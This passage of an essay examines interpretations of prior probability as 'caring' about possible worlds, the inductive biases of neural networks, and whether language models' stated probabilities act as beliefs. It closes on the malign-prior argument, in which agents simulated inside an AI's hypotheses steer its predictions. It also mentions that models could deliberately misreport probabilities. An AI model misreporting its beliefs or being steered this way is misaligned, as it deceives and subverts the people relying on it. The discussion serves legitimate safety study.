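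The match with ordinary behaviour is not evidence for the view, however. As one of Garrabrant's readers pointed out, anyone can take a bizarre belief about what exists and choose values that make the resulting decisions normal. Another reader said that his own values would not fit, because if he learned that "existence" meant nothing, he would change what he cared about and therefore what he decided. The match holds only for people who care about worlds in proportion to their simplicity, and most of the objections are about whether anyone does or should.

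### Wishful thinking

If the weights are up to us, it is unclear why we shouldn't put them all on worlds where things go well. A commenter under *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* saw no reason to prefer science's simplicity prior, under which the world can kill him, to a "wishful thinking" prior under which everything works out. He argued that he succeeds without trying in infinitely many worlds, and succeeds in infinitely many others only if he covers his skin in red paint, so he asked why he should work hard for the sake of the simple worlds.

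Dai answered that the commenter doesn't care only about the lucky worlds, because he also wants things to go better in the others. Dai said that for the same reason the commenter doesn't rewrite his utility function to give everything infinite utility. As a test, Dai asked whether you would start putting all your money into lottery tickets if someone proved to you that all possible worlds are real. If you would carry on much as before, you may already care more about simple worlds.

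A reader raised a similar challenge, asking Garrabrant why he didn't walk into a casino and care very hard about winning. Another reader explained that this confuses two kinds of caring. Wanting to win means giving the winning worlds high utility. Caring in the relevant sense would mean treating everything in the losing worlds, including his family's rent, as unimportant. Someone who cared this way would bet the rent and, by Garrabrant's weights, lose it in most worlds. Garrabrant does care about those worlds, so he has no reason to adopt values that neglect them.

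These replies explain why ordinary people don't think wishfully, but they don't show that a person who sincerely cared only about winning worlds would be making a mistake. If weights are credences, we can tell her she is wrong about her chances. On the caring view, we can only say that her values are strange, or argue with her about what is worth caring about. Dai thinks such arguments exist but admits they are usually much weaker than arguments about rationality.

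### Anticipation and surprise

Garrabrant imagines a critic who objects that caring about simple worlds isn't the same as expecting to see one. Garrabrant replies that he prepares for simple things to happen because his actions matter more to him when they do, and he asks what anticipation could add to that. The critic feels that something is missing but can't say what.

Fallenstein found a difference between the two. Suppose that very simple laws, without intervention, produce our history, including the evolution of orchids. Now imagine that someone altered that history so that orchids never evolved, without changing the laws. People in the altered world would do the same experiments, find the same laws, and wrongly conclude that those laws alone had produced their history. We can't rule out that we are in their position, and that orchids are the result of an intervention. There are many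 ways to interfere with a history and only one way to leave it alone, so if no world exists more than another, it seems unlikely that we live in the untouched one.

A believer in the simplicity prior can say that we probably live in the untouched world, because it has the shortest description. Garrabrant can't say this in the same sense. Fallenstein answers for him that everyone who finds simple laws should act as if nobody had interfered, because the results matter most in the world where that is true. The sentence "I live in a simple world" then expresses a good policy for people like us, though the sentence may be false for most people who follow the policy.

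The critic also asks why our world looks simple if most worlds are complicated. Garrabrant replies, "Unlikely by what measure?" Calling order improbable assumes weights that measure how much of each world there is, and he denies that such weights exist. His reply is consistent, and it goes further than Dai's comparison with a lottery winner, because a lottery has odds. But it means that he can't explain why we see order, and anyone who thinks that daily order needs explaining will prefer a view that offers an explanation.

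### Where such care could have come from

Another reader asked whether evolution had made us care about all possible worlds in proportion to their simplicity and, if so, whether this concern first appeared in monkeys, fish or bacteria. Bacteria seem adapted to the environment they live in, not to a mixture of every possible environment. If evolution resembles learning, it should equip a mind with what it has already learned, since starting again from a prior over all worlds would waste effort.

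Garrabrant replied that even bacteria rely on simplicity in a sense, since they work only if chemistry stays the same from one day to the next. He also pointed out that nothing he does affects a world that doesn't contain him. Caring about such worlds makes no difference to his decisions, so natural selection doesn't act against it.

This shows that selection permits such care, but not that it would produce it. Kutta, another reader, made the more modest claim that evolution explains why we find simple models attractive, since they are easier to remember and reason with. Kutta thought that mathematicians extend this taste to abstract structures, and that our concern for people evolved separately.

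Selection also can't favor care for worlds with permanently steady laws over care for worlds whose laws have been steady only until now. Garrabrant accepts that creatures with our habits evolve in both kinds of world. If he cares far less about worlds whose laws change tomorrow, his ancestors' success doesn't explain why.

### People whose physics is complicated

Kutta objected, mainly on moral grounds, that people are high-level patterns and that it makes little sense to care less about someone because the physics underneath her is ugly. A monkey running on a complicated rule would have the same life as one running on a simple rule. Another reader agreed that people in complicated worlds may be less beautiful in some abstract way, but said he should help them if he could.

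The size of the discount makes this worse. If one world takes 20 bits fewer to describe than another, Garrabrant gives it 2^20 (about a million) times the weight. That seems to mean that one person in the simpler world matters more than 900,000 people in the other.

Garrabrant says he is comparing two infinite clusters of worlds, not numbers of people. No fact determines which cluster is larger, because we can match each world in either cluster with a million worlds in the other. A critic who accuses him of unfairness needs a measure that defines equal treatment.

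Dai suggested a measure under which equal care gives the same result. Suppose worlds are described by programs written at the start of endless tapes of 0s and 1s, and we care equally about every possible tape. A world with a 10-bit program takes up 1 in 2^10 of the tapes, because the machine ignores the rest of the tape. One with a 30-bit program takes up only 1 in 2^30. There are therefore about a million times as many copies of the simple world, even though nobody in the complicated world counts for less than anyone else.

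The answer depends on the machine that reads the tapes, as another commenter noticed. It also relies on the idea of "more copies", which Garrabrant rejects because he recognises no measure apart from the one he assigns. He can still say that his weights are as fair as any others. But if fairness has no meaning without a measure, he can't use it to persuade someone who prefers a different measure. The reader who wanted to help people in complicated worlds could choose a measure that favours them, and Garrabrant would have no grounds to call it unfair.

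### Impossible worlds

If probabilities are beliefs, someone who gives probability to a world where 2 + 2 = 5 has made a logical error. A commenter worried that the caring view can't explain why this is an error. If a prior is just a pattern of care, then calling something impossible might only mean that one doesn't care about the worlds in which it happens, and people in those worlds could say the same about ours.

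One reply is that we do care about some impossible situations, and have to. You would probably pay a penny to stop your loved ones from dying if some distant, uncomputed digit of pi is even, and another penny to stop them from dying if it is odd. One of those situations is logically impossible, but you can't tell which, and a decision theory that ignored either would lead you to choose badly.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes a more extreme case, in which Omega uses the millionth digit of pi in place of the coin and the agent starts by giving odd and even a weight of one half each. By the same arithmetic as before, a policy of paying is worth $4,950. An agent that keeps its initial weights will still pay after it has calculated the digit, even when the answer seems as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. This looks much less reasonable than paying after a coin toss, because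 there is no possible world where the payment does any good.

Garrabrant avoids part of the problem by treating uncertainty about mathematics separately. He says that if any real probabilities remain in his theory, they are about mathematics. So he may still need degrees of belief for some questions, and an account of why some degrees of belief are better than others. The caring view would then cover the choice between possible worlds without replacing belief entirely.

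### The announcing voice

Fallenstein agreed with much of Garrabrant's picture, and found a collection of worlds without a measure more plausible than one with a measure. But a thought experiment suggested that we don't favor simpler worlds as strongly as Garrabrant's formula implies.

If all mathematically possible worlds exist, some version of you will finish reading this and hear a voice announce that you live in a mathematical multiverse without a measure. Everyone on Earth who is awake and able to hear will hear the same words. That version of you lives in a world with a long description, because the description has to cover everything in an ordinary world plus the announcement.

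Fallenstein thought the following plan was rather good. Until you hear the voice, or see something equally disorderly, you act as if existing really differs from not existing, and you put some effort into understanding the difference. If the voice speaks, you switch to acting on the view that no world is more real than another. But if the announcement takes 200 bits to describe, Garrabrant's weights make the world with the voice about 10^60 times less important than the same world without it, so preparing to act well there would be pointless.

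The plan can also appeal to someone whose care is as steep as Garrabrant's. Suppose she is 90% confident that there is no measure. Suppose also that acting on the right view is worth one unit if there is no measure and ten units if there is one. Acting as if there is a measure then has an expected value of 0.1 × 10 = 1, and acting as if there is none has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. She should therefore follow the first part of the plan, even if she gives no weight to worlds with a voice. Fallenstein thought that more would be at stake if existence turned out to be real, so we can't tell how steeply we care from the plan's appeal alone.

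But Fallenstein also relied on a more direct intuition, which is harder to explain away. A simple world with one disorderly event added seems to matter almost as much as the same world without it. If a voice spoke from the sky for a minute, the billions of people who heard it would still have their lives to live, and it is hard to believe that they would matter 10^60 times less because of it.

We can't fix this by making the weights fall more slowly for all worlds. If each extra bit reduced a world's weight by a tenth instead of a half, the number of worlds would grow faster than their weights shrank, and their total weight would be infinite. Someone who wants to protect the people who heard the voice has to make an exception for worlds like theirs, and accept that other complicated worlds count for very little.

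### Care that fits in a finite brain

Dai replied in 2014 that we may not care about simplicity for its own sake. In his view, the original argument for Solomonoff's prior was only that it is close enough to the right prior, whatever that is, for the two priors' predictions to converge.

He thinks something similar may hold for care. A human brain contains a finite amount of information, so the way it distributes its care over possible worlds can't differ too much from some universal prior. An agent that used the universal prior would therefore seem fairly reasonable to us, although by our own standards it would have the wrong values.

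As with hypotheses, if a pattern of care takes k bits to describe, a universal prior gives everything at least about 2^−k times the weight that the pattern gives it. This allows for Fallenstein's intuition. "Care about simple worlds, but don't mark them down for this announcement" takes about 200 more bits to describe than plain simplicity, and a brain can easily hold that.

But this limit is loose. If someone's pattern of care took a million bits to describe, the universal prior could undervalue things she cares about by a factor of 2^1,000,000. Evidence corrects such differences only where they affect predictions. If two agents disagree about the relative importance of two kinds of world that will look the same to them for their whole lives, nothing they see will bring their weights closer together.

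Dai concluded we should hesitate before saying that we do or should care more about simple worlds. Some other distribution of care is just as plausible, and the universal prior may distract us from finding it. He thought progress probably requires understanding better what it means for people to have certain values, since we aren't built with utility functions, and what makes some values the ones we ought to have.

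### Matolcsi's allocation of care

Matolcsi accepts the caring view but not Garrabrant's weights. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), he argues that mathematical simplicity is only one of many things he cares about. We could also rank worlds by how dramatic they are and give a weight of 1/2 to the most dramatic, 1/4 to the next, and so on. This seems to him about as good a starting point as simplicity. He suspects that simplicity appeals to us because we have already seen physics succeed, which would mean that a prior based on simplicity already uses that evidence.

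He imagines a voice from a burning bush that claims to be God and says this is the most just of all possible worlds, full of spirits and miracles. He thinks it would be odd to walk away and explain that one has already decided to care only about mathematically simple worlds.

His alternative is Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care, or OSAC. An agent divides her care among many distributions, each a way of weighting worlds and the moments within them. One might put more weight on simple laws, another on drama, and another on beauty. Each distribution can contribute only a limited amount of utility. If a distribution that covers all of space gets 2% of her care, filling the universe with joy contributes that 2%, and learning that there are a hundred times as many stars doesn't raise it to 200%. She chooses whatever does the most good in total, counting the effects of everyone whose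 decisions match hers.

The limits stop any one distribution from dominating the others on the grounds that it contains a trillion times more people than anyone had thought. In the discussion under the same post, Matolcsi called this feature crucial.

He gives simple worlds only 0.1% of his care and still concludes that he should act almost entirely for their benefit. His argument depends on which worlds someone in his position can influence. He compares it to a policy of buying a sword if you have seen a lot of dragons and not otherwise, which is a good policy for someone who cares about both worlds with dragons and worlds without them. Having seen no dragons, he follows the part of the policy written for that case, and on this account updating is nothing more than that.

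Our world seems to run on a few simple laws, so his actions directly affect the 0.1% of his care that goes to simple worlds. They can affect dramatic worlds only in some roundabout way. Perhaps a god in the most dramatic world raises its heirs in simple-looking places and then brings them home. Matolcsi gives 0.1% weight to the idea that acting in a simple-looking world is the best way to influence any particular other kind, and divides this by four because such stories are unnatural. The other distributions therefore provide

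99.9% × 0.1% × 1/4 ≈ 0.025%,

compared with 0.1% from simple worlds. That makes 0.025 / 0.125, or 20% of his influence. Two further steps reduce it:

| Stage | Simple worlds | All other distributions | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| initial care | 0.1% | 99.9% | stipulated |
| influence, after seeing simple laws | 80% | 20% | calculated from stipulated numbers |
| after considering that he lives at a crucial time | 90% | 10% | judgement |
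| after considering how little he knows about helping the others | 99% | 1% | judgement |

The third row reflects his view that people alive now can affect the future of a simple world far more than a medieval peasant could, but that a god looking for heirs might not care which century they came from. The last row reflects his ignorance of what such a god would want. He gives no calculation for either row and says all the numbers are "kind of made up", though he thinks the conclusion is roughly right.

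The initial 0.1% hardly matters, because it appears on both sides of the comparison. If he gave simple worlds 10% of his care and also used 10% for the roundabout stories, the other distributions would have 18% of his influence at the second stage instead of 20%.

Using the same number twice matters much more. Matolcsi defends it by saying that both numbers measure how strange it is for him or a god to give simple physics a special value. But he could be unusual in this respect. If the roundabout stories deserved 1% and simple worlds still had 0.1% of his care, the other distributions would hold 71% of his influence at the second stage. The same proportional reductions after that would leave them with about 9% instead of 1%. He would still act mainly for simple worlds, but largely because of the two judgements at the end.

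As for the remaining 1%, he can't tell what would help such worlds, so he thinks he should become someone who would decide well in strange circumstances, and perhaps call his grandparents a little more often.

OSAC also applies to questions about physics. Suppose two equally attractive theories each describe a million worlds, which differ in the value of one constant. On theory A every world can support life, and on theory B only one can, though B doesn't specify which. If we count inhabited worlds, the fact that we are alive makes B a million times less likely than A. But Matolcsi also cares somewhat about the average quality of life within each theory. If he gives a weight of 1 to the inhabited worlds of both theories together, and a further 0.1 to those of each theory separately, then B accounts for 0.1 / 1.2, or 8.3%, of what he can influence, and he would bet on B at those odds.

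If B had instead named the one constant that allows life, and scientists measured that value, he would become almost certain of B. Someone in that position can affect about a millionth of what matters under A but everything that matters under B. Both results seem sensible, but the 8.3% comes directly from the stipulated 0.1.

Another consequence is less welcome. Suppose there are two equally weighted branches, and a cruel civilisation fills one of them with lives at −10. If everyone in the other branch dies, the average over inhabited branches is −10. If the people there instead fill their branch with lives at 0, the average rises to −5, although nobody in the cruel branch is better off. Someone who wants only to reduce suffering would therefore have a reason to create more people. Matolcsi tentatively accepts this, though it is the conclusion he is least comfortable with. He allows that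 others could avoid it by caring only about physically defined distributions, which count empty branches too.

He can also refuse to care about the golden obelisks and printed worlds that caused trouble for UDASSA, since he doesn't have to define his weights by a formula. But he worries that this freedom would let him keep adding distributions until he got the answer he wanted to a puzzle. He hopes to find out how serious this problem is by asking other people to apply OSAC to puzzles he hasn't discussed and seeing whether they reach the same conclusions.

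## Do learned systems carry priors that their developers chose?

Matolcsi feared he might keep adjusting his allocation of care until it gave the results he wanted. Developers of machine-learning systems can do the same with their designs, but they can check the results against data. Every system has to generalise beyond the examples it learned from, and its inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others that fit those examples equally well. Researchers often call this tendency a prior, but they use the word for several different things.

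### Four things called a model's prior

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The architecture is the layout of the formula. Developers start with random parameters, and a procedure called an optimiser adjusts them until the outputs fit the training examples. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Developers usually fine-tune it afterwards, which means training it further on chosen examples or on ratings of its answers.

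| What "prior" can mean | Developer choices that affect it most |
|---|---|
| how often random parameters produce each function | architecture, spread of the initial parameters |
| preferences that training adds | optimiser, measure of error, when to stop |
| the trained model's predictions before it reads a prompt | mixture of training data, then fine-tuning |
| the probabilities it states when someone asks | fine-tuning, along with the user's wording |

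Several things could be called a model's prior, and they can differ. Fine-tuning could teach a model to answer "about 50%" whenever someone asks about rain, without changing which functions its architecture favours. A model's prediction before it reads a prompt is a prediction about text, and the chance that a document begins with the word "rain" has little to do with the weather.

### Random parameters and umbrella policies

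A very small network shows how random parameters turn into a prior. Suppose its input x is 1 if the forecast is "rain" and 0 if it is "dry". The network computes wx + b and outputs "take the umbrella" if the result is positive and "leave it" otherwise. It can represent all four of the walker's policies, given suitable values of w and b.

If w and b are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, "always take" and "always leave" each have probability 3/8, while "take only after 'rain'" and "take only after 'dry'" each have probability 1/8. The constant policies are more common because b affects the output after both forecasts, so the two outputs usually match.

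Suppose the only training example is that the walker left her umbrella after hearing "dry". The rules "always leave" and "take only after 'rain'" both fit it, and the prior favours "always leave" by three to one. If we keep drawing parameters until they fit the example, the resulting network has a 75% chance of leaving the umbrella after "rain", even though the example doesn't cover that case.

A developer can change this by drawing w from a curve eight times as wide. Each constant policy then has a probability of about 0.27 and each of the others about 0.23, so the combined probability of the constant policies falls from 75% to 54%.

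### Measuring the prior on a larger problem

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, did the same with functions that take seven bits and return one bit. Each function is a table with 128 rows, so there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. Their network had ten layers of 40 units and could represent all of them. They drew 100 million sets of random parameters and recorded which function each set produced.

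To measure a function's complexity, they wrote its 128 outputs as a string and applied a Lempel-Ziv measure, which gives a low value to strings with repeated patterns. They couldn't use Kolmogorov complexity because it can't be computed. It would also have been little use for such short strings, since even Tromp's interpreter for his tiny language is longer than 128 bits. Mingard and colleagues report that other practical measures give similar results.

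The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, much as in a universal prior. The rate of the fall matters because the number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, with about 2^K functions of complexity K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^−K, every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. If the probability is instead proportional to 2^−0.9K, each level has 1,024 times the total probability of the level 100 bits simpler, so a random draw will nearly always be complex.

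The researchers could vary this rate because their network used tanh as its activation function, the curve that a network applies to each unit's sum before passing it on. With tanh, drawing the parameters from a wider bell curve weakens the preference for simple functions. At a standard deviation of 1, the total probability was nearly even across levels of complexity. At 8, the researchers estimated that the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but this wasn't enough to offset the larger number of complex functions.

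They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 rows and tested them on the rest, with 1,000 random starts for each target. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any 64 rows perfectly. A learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance on the other rows. The network with the strong simplicity bias did well on simple targets, and the one with the weakened bias made significantly more errors. Both did poorly on very complex targets.

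A further test capped the complexity of the functions a learner could return. Raising the cap above the target's complexity made the random learner steadily worse, because it found more wrong functions that fit. The higher cap made little difference to the strongly biased network, which rarely chose complex functions anyway.

In small networks, most of the preference seems to be present before training starts rather than to come from the optimiser. Mingard and colleagues multiplied the measured prior over complexity by an estimate of how well functions at each level of complexity fit the training rows. The product closely predicted the complexity of the functions that trained networks found, for both settings of the bias. Other studies have found that quite different optimisers reach solutions that generalise about equally well.

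The pattern was similar for images. The researchers trained networks on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and 5,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10. More layers and a wider spread of initial parameters led to more errors on new images. When the researchers made the target more complex by corrupting a quarter or half of the digit labels, the strongly biased networks lost part of their advantage.

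We should be careful about applying this to large language models. The researchers couldn't do the full Bayesian calculation even for the image networks, and they think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases the optimiser adds.

### Biases that developers selected

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of a network that produce the simplicity bias. They also gave networks random parameters, evaluated each network on a grid of inputs, and measured how rapidly the output varied and how well it compressed. Networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with 0 and leave positive ones unchanged, nearly always produced simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their parameters. With tanh or sine activations, complexity rose steeply with depth and parameter size. Connections that let a signal skip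 a layer lowered complexity, multiplying signals together raised it, and the number of units per layer had no effect.

They also built a network that weighted all frequencies equally, so slow and rapid variation were equally likely. Its random functions looked like white noise, and although it could be trained, it was useless in practice. Weighting frequencies equally is itself a choice of prior, and a bad one for ordinary data.

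No-free-lunch theorems show that no bias is good for every problem. If all 2^128 tables are equally likely to be the target, then after any 64 rows each remaining output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so every learner gets half of them right on average. Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that real problems are not distributed so evenly. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits, yet compressible data are common in practice. They argue that real problems share much of their structure and that neural networks are well suited to it.

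This supports using the networks, but it doesn't justify simplicity independently of experience. We know that real problems share this structure because we have solved many of them. Like Goodman's preference for entrenched words, the argument relies on a record of past success, which developers have when they choose an architecture.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, tested how well trial and error had guided developers' choice of activation functions. They used a program to design new ones. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve the network's results on examples not used in training. For image classification, a search that started from ReLU ended near GeLU, a smooth version of ReLU already in wide use. Accuracy improved very little, so trial and error had apparently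 brought the field close to a local optimum.

The simplicity bias was less helpful elsewhere. When the networks had to output a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, the designed activations gave clearly better results by allowing more complex functions. The images were the same in both tasks, so the inputs alone do not determine which bias is best. On 16 collections of tabular data, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and designed activations closed the gap.

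A search that started from a flat line rather than from ReLU found wavy curves that classified images about as well as ReLU did. Developers choose ReLU over tanh in deep networks because it works, but the choice between ReLU and the wavy curves is arbitrary as far as accuracy on those datasets goes. The random starting point is also arbitrary, and in the Boolean experiments different starting points led to different functions that all fit the training rows.

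### Is an architecture like a reference machine?

A reference machine turns random bits into strings, and an architecture turns random parameters into functions. In both cases, some outputs are much more likely than others even though the inputs seem to be treated evenly, and someone chose the machine or architecture.

Architectures have no general guarantee like the invariance theorem, but for any two of them we can define a number that corresponds to the interpreter's length. It is the largest factor by which one prior exceeds the other for any function, measured in bits. For the two umbrella networks, this factor is 0.23 / 0.125, or about 0.9 bits. One example that halves the weight of the wrong policies would more than offset this difference.

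The gap between the two Boolean networks is much larger. A function 10^25 times as probable as the average has a probability of about 3 × 10^−14. If the strongly biased network produced that function in 1% of draws, the difference would be about 38 bits. Cancelling it would take about 38 examples, each halving the weight of the rival functions.

As with rival programs, extra data help to choose between functions only if they include inputs on which the functions disagree. Once training covers all 128 rows, only one function fits and the prior no longer matters. Teney and colleagues trained networks on images in which more than one feature could predict the label. Networks with different activation functions tended to learn different features. A million more images in which the same features predicted the label would not show which feature was the right one. An agent that acts on such a generalisation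 may also never collect the examples that would correct it, as when a bad prior keeps AIXI from trying an action.

The analogy between choosing an architecture and choosing a reference machine fails in two ways. A universal machine can run every program, while a network of fixed size can represent only some functions. If one architecture gives zero weight to a function that another can represent, the gap between their priors is infinite and no data will close it. Also, developers discard architectures that do badly, whereas nobody judges a reference machine by its results before using it. An architecture that favours an absurd hypothesis, such as Bigfoot being in the next room, is therefore unlikely to survive if the tests include cases where the bias would show.

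### The training data as a prior

With enough data and a flexible enough network, the architecture matters less and the mixture of training data acts as the prior. Suppose a developer trains a network on sequences of coin tosses, 90% of them from fair coins and 10% from coins with two heads. To minimise its average error, measured by −log₂ of the probability it gave to each next toss, the network has to predict like a Bayesian who starts with a weight of 0.9 on the coin being fair and 0.1 on it having two heads.

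Before any toss, it should give heads a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. After five heads in a row, the two-headed coin has a weight of about 0.78, and the probability of another head is about 0.89. If the developer had used equal numbers of the two coins, the two predictions for heads would have been 0.75 and about 0.98.

This difference persists with more training on the same mixture, because training brings each network closer to the Bayesian prediction for its own mixture. Evidence in the prompt can offset it. The mixtures differ by a factor of nine in the odds they give the two-headed coin, and each head doubles those odds, so four extra heads are more than enough.

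Grau-Moya and colleagues applied this idea to Solomonoff's prior in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They generated training sequences by running programs on universal Turing machines, then trained networks to predict the sequences. Their results suggest that networks can learn general prediction strategies from such data. Choosing the reference machine is part of choosing the training data, as is setting the limits on program length and running time that make it possible to generate the data.

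A learner that doesn't know which machine produced its data has to infer the machine too. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes an ideal learner of this kind, which starts with weights over the universal priors. It can't be computed, and someone would still have to choose those weights.

Real networks only approximate the Bayesian prediction, and how well they do so depends on the mixture. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, prove that a network can have a small average shortfall in training and still make very large errors in rare tasks. Suppose a certain opening stretch of text occurs in one training sequence out of 2^20 (about a million). A network could replace its next 10,485 predictions after this opening with coin flips, and its expected training loss per sequence would rise by at most 0.01 bits, which a developer would hardly notice.

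But in a task that always begins with this opening and continues in a fixed way, the network would get no better than even odds on 10,485 consecutive steps, for a total squared error of about 5,243. A perfect Bayesian that gave the task a prior weight of 2^−20 would have a total squared error of at most 14 over the whole infinite sequence.

The same theory explains why average scores can still look good. If tasks come up as often in use as they did in training, the extra error is on average about as large as the training shortfall. If some tasks become up to C times as common, the bound on the error grows roughly in proportion to C for large C. Li and Teng take this as a reason to add synthetic data or fine-tuning for tasks that matter but are rare in the original mixture. A developer who does so raises the prior weight of those tasks because they matter, so the weights partly reflect what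 the developer cares about.

Fine-tuning on ratings mixes the two more thoroughly. A common method rewards highly rated answers but penalises the model for moving away from its earlier probabilities. With the simplest form of the penalty, the best new probability for each answer is proportional to

(earlier probability) × e^(reward).

Suppose a model gives "rain" and "dry" a probability of one half each, and raters then reward "rain" by 1.1 units more than "dry". Since e^1.1 is about 3, the model should now answer "rain" 75% of the time. Another model might have learned 75% from its training data and received equal rewards for both answers. Both models give the same outputs, so an observer can't tell from them whether the 75% came from data or partly from what raters liked.

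### Are stated probabilities coherent?

When users ask a language model how likely something is, it answers with a number in words or digits. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for studying whether models give in to their users, calls these numbers the model's "beliefs" but does not assume that they match anything inside the model. Whether they count as beliefs depends partly on whether they follow the rules of probability, and the evidence on that is mixed.

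*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests whether models' answers follow several of these rules. The probabilities of exclusive options that cover every case should sum to 1, an event should not be more probable than a broader one that includes it, and two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability. Models' answers often violated these rules when the questions came in separate conversations, but the stronger models' answers were mostly consistent with them within a single conversation. That consistency may come more from the earlier answers, which the model can see and match, than from the model itself.

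Without intermediate reasoning, the models also updated inaccurately on new evidence, even in a simple case where a formula gives the exact answer. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites earlier findings that larger models break other logical and probabilistic rules less often than smaller ones.

Another test uses the model's own predictions instead of stated numbers. A Bayesian's current probability must equal the average of its possible probabilities after the next observation, weighted by how likely each observation is. With the 90/10 mixture of coins, the probability of heads is 0.55 now and would be about 0.59 after a head or 0.5 after a tail. The weighted average is 0.55 × 0.59 + 0.45 × 0.5, or about 0.55. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that earlier experiments with simple synthetic data found modern language models violating this condition.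 So a model trained on a mixture need not behave like the ideal Bayesian for that mixture.

A model's outputs may also not match a probability it states. In *Failure to Mix* (2025), researchers asked models to produce a 1 with a given probability and a 0 otherwise, but the frequency of 1s did not match that probability. When they asked for several outputs at once, the later ones seemed to compensate for the earlier ones, and even with ten outputs the number of 1s had the wrong distribution. A person who is 60% confident of rain can't reliably generate random numbers either, so this is not strong evidence against models having beliefs. But it does mean we can't infer the probability a model would state from how often it gives an answer.

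### Do stated probabilities predict choices?

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities that models stated with the decisions the models made. They gave patient descriptions to models from 2025 for four medical tasks, such as detecting heart disease. In one conversation, they asked for the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

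If a model's stated probability reflects all the information the model uses, then once that probability is known, the model's decision should not help predict whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of being ill but diagnoses only half of them. If 40% of the diagnosed patients turn out to be ill, compared with 20% of the others, the decisions used information that the stated probability left out.

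All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, though often by a small margin. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, and by about 5 or 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. Choices usually moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly showed this pattern, and only one clearly violated it.

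The researchers did not have to assume particular utilities, but they did assume that the value of a diagnosis depends only on whether the patient is ill. Without this assumption, any pattern of choices would fit some utilities, since a model could prefer to diagnose certain patients. Savage needed a similar assumption to get probabilities from bets. Yamin and colleagues add that a model could pass both tests while deliberately misreporting, and that fine-tuning might distort stated probabilities, though they did not test for either.

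Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether a single hidden number could account for many answers. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they gave nine models 16 prompts, three asking how likely something was and 13 asking for a decision. They inferred the hidden number from some answers and used it to predict the others.

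For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80 to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They stayed accurate when the researchers fitted their method on two areas and applied it to the third. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. In the best models, one stated probability recovered over 90% of this predictive success. Weaker models did much worse on both measures.

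The researchers worded some of the same decisions in different ways. A bet that wins two points if the event occurs and loses one if it doesn't is worth taking when the probability is above one third. Other versions stated that threshold directly or said that missing the event would be twice as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models often had a higher threshold for acting when the prompt described a bet. Such effects largely disappeared in the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra.

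### Beliefs, decision weights or neither?

The distribution over functions that comes from random parameters affects which function a network learns. It is not a belief, and it is not a decision weight because nothing multiplies it by a utility. Predictions about text become decision weights only if the system, or someone using it, uses them to compare options.

Smolin and Wilder's results give a better case for stated probabilities. In the strongest models, a stated probability combines with the payoffs in a prompt roughly as a decision weight should. Interpretationism holds that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational believer predicts its actions well enough. By that standard, these models had beliefs about the patients, players and experiments. A realist who thinks the Zen monk has beliefs would want evidence of an inner state that does more than predict choices. *Superficial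 Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) claims only a weak, "superficial" kind of belief on similar grounds. The models it tested chose between options with four graded features, and their choices followed stable priorities, which one could equally call values.

The choices also don't show whether the model is acting on its beliefs or its values. Suppose a model takes the two-to-one bet only when its stated probability is above one half. It may weigh a lost point twice as heavily as a gained one, or it may act as if an event has a probability of one third whenever it states one half. Both explanations predict the same threshold. Smolin and Wilder avoid the problem by using the stated probability to fix the scale of the hidden one.

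It is also unclear whose belief the stated probability would be. When the researchers had a model reason several times about the same case, differences in its line of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities it stated. A model can therefore act on different probabilities in two runs, even with identical parameters. The developer's choices set the range of these probabilities, but chance in the reasoning helps determine which one guides a decision.

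## How should an AI system weigh possible worlds?

Anyone who builds an AI system to make decisions has to give it weights for possible worlds, and may get them wrong. One proposal is to give the system a universal prior. Another is to give it several priors and have it guard against the worst case. The system could also combine the priors of the people it serves, or treat the weights as values that people can revise later. These proposals differ most in what happens when the initial weights are bad.

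### Agents inside the hypotheses

A system with a universal prior would eventually correct most false expectations about what it observes, because every computable hypothesis starts with some weight. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that its predictions could still go wrong just when they matter most, because some hypotheses describe worlds whose intelligent inhabitants might try to steer the predictions. Researchers call a prior that allows this "malign".

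Xu (2020) sets out the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Suppose an AI system uses a universal prior to predict what someone will type next. One program simulates our universe from the beginning and reads off what the person types. Our laws of physics may be short to write down, but the program must also specify where in the universe the keyboard is. Another program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants are simulating ours, and reads off their prediction. The prior penalises only a program's length, not its running time, so simulating another universe first may add little to the penalty.

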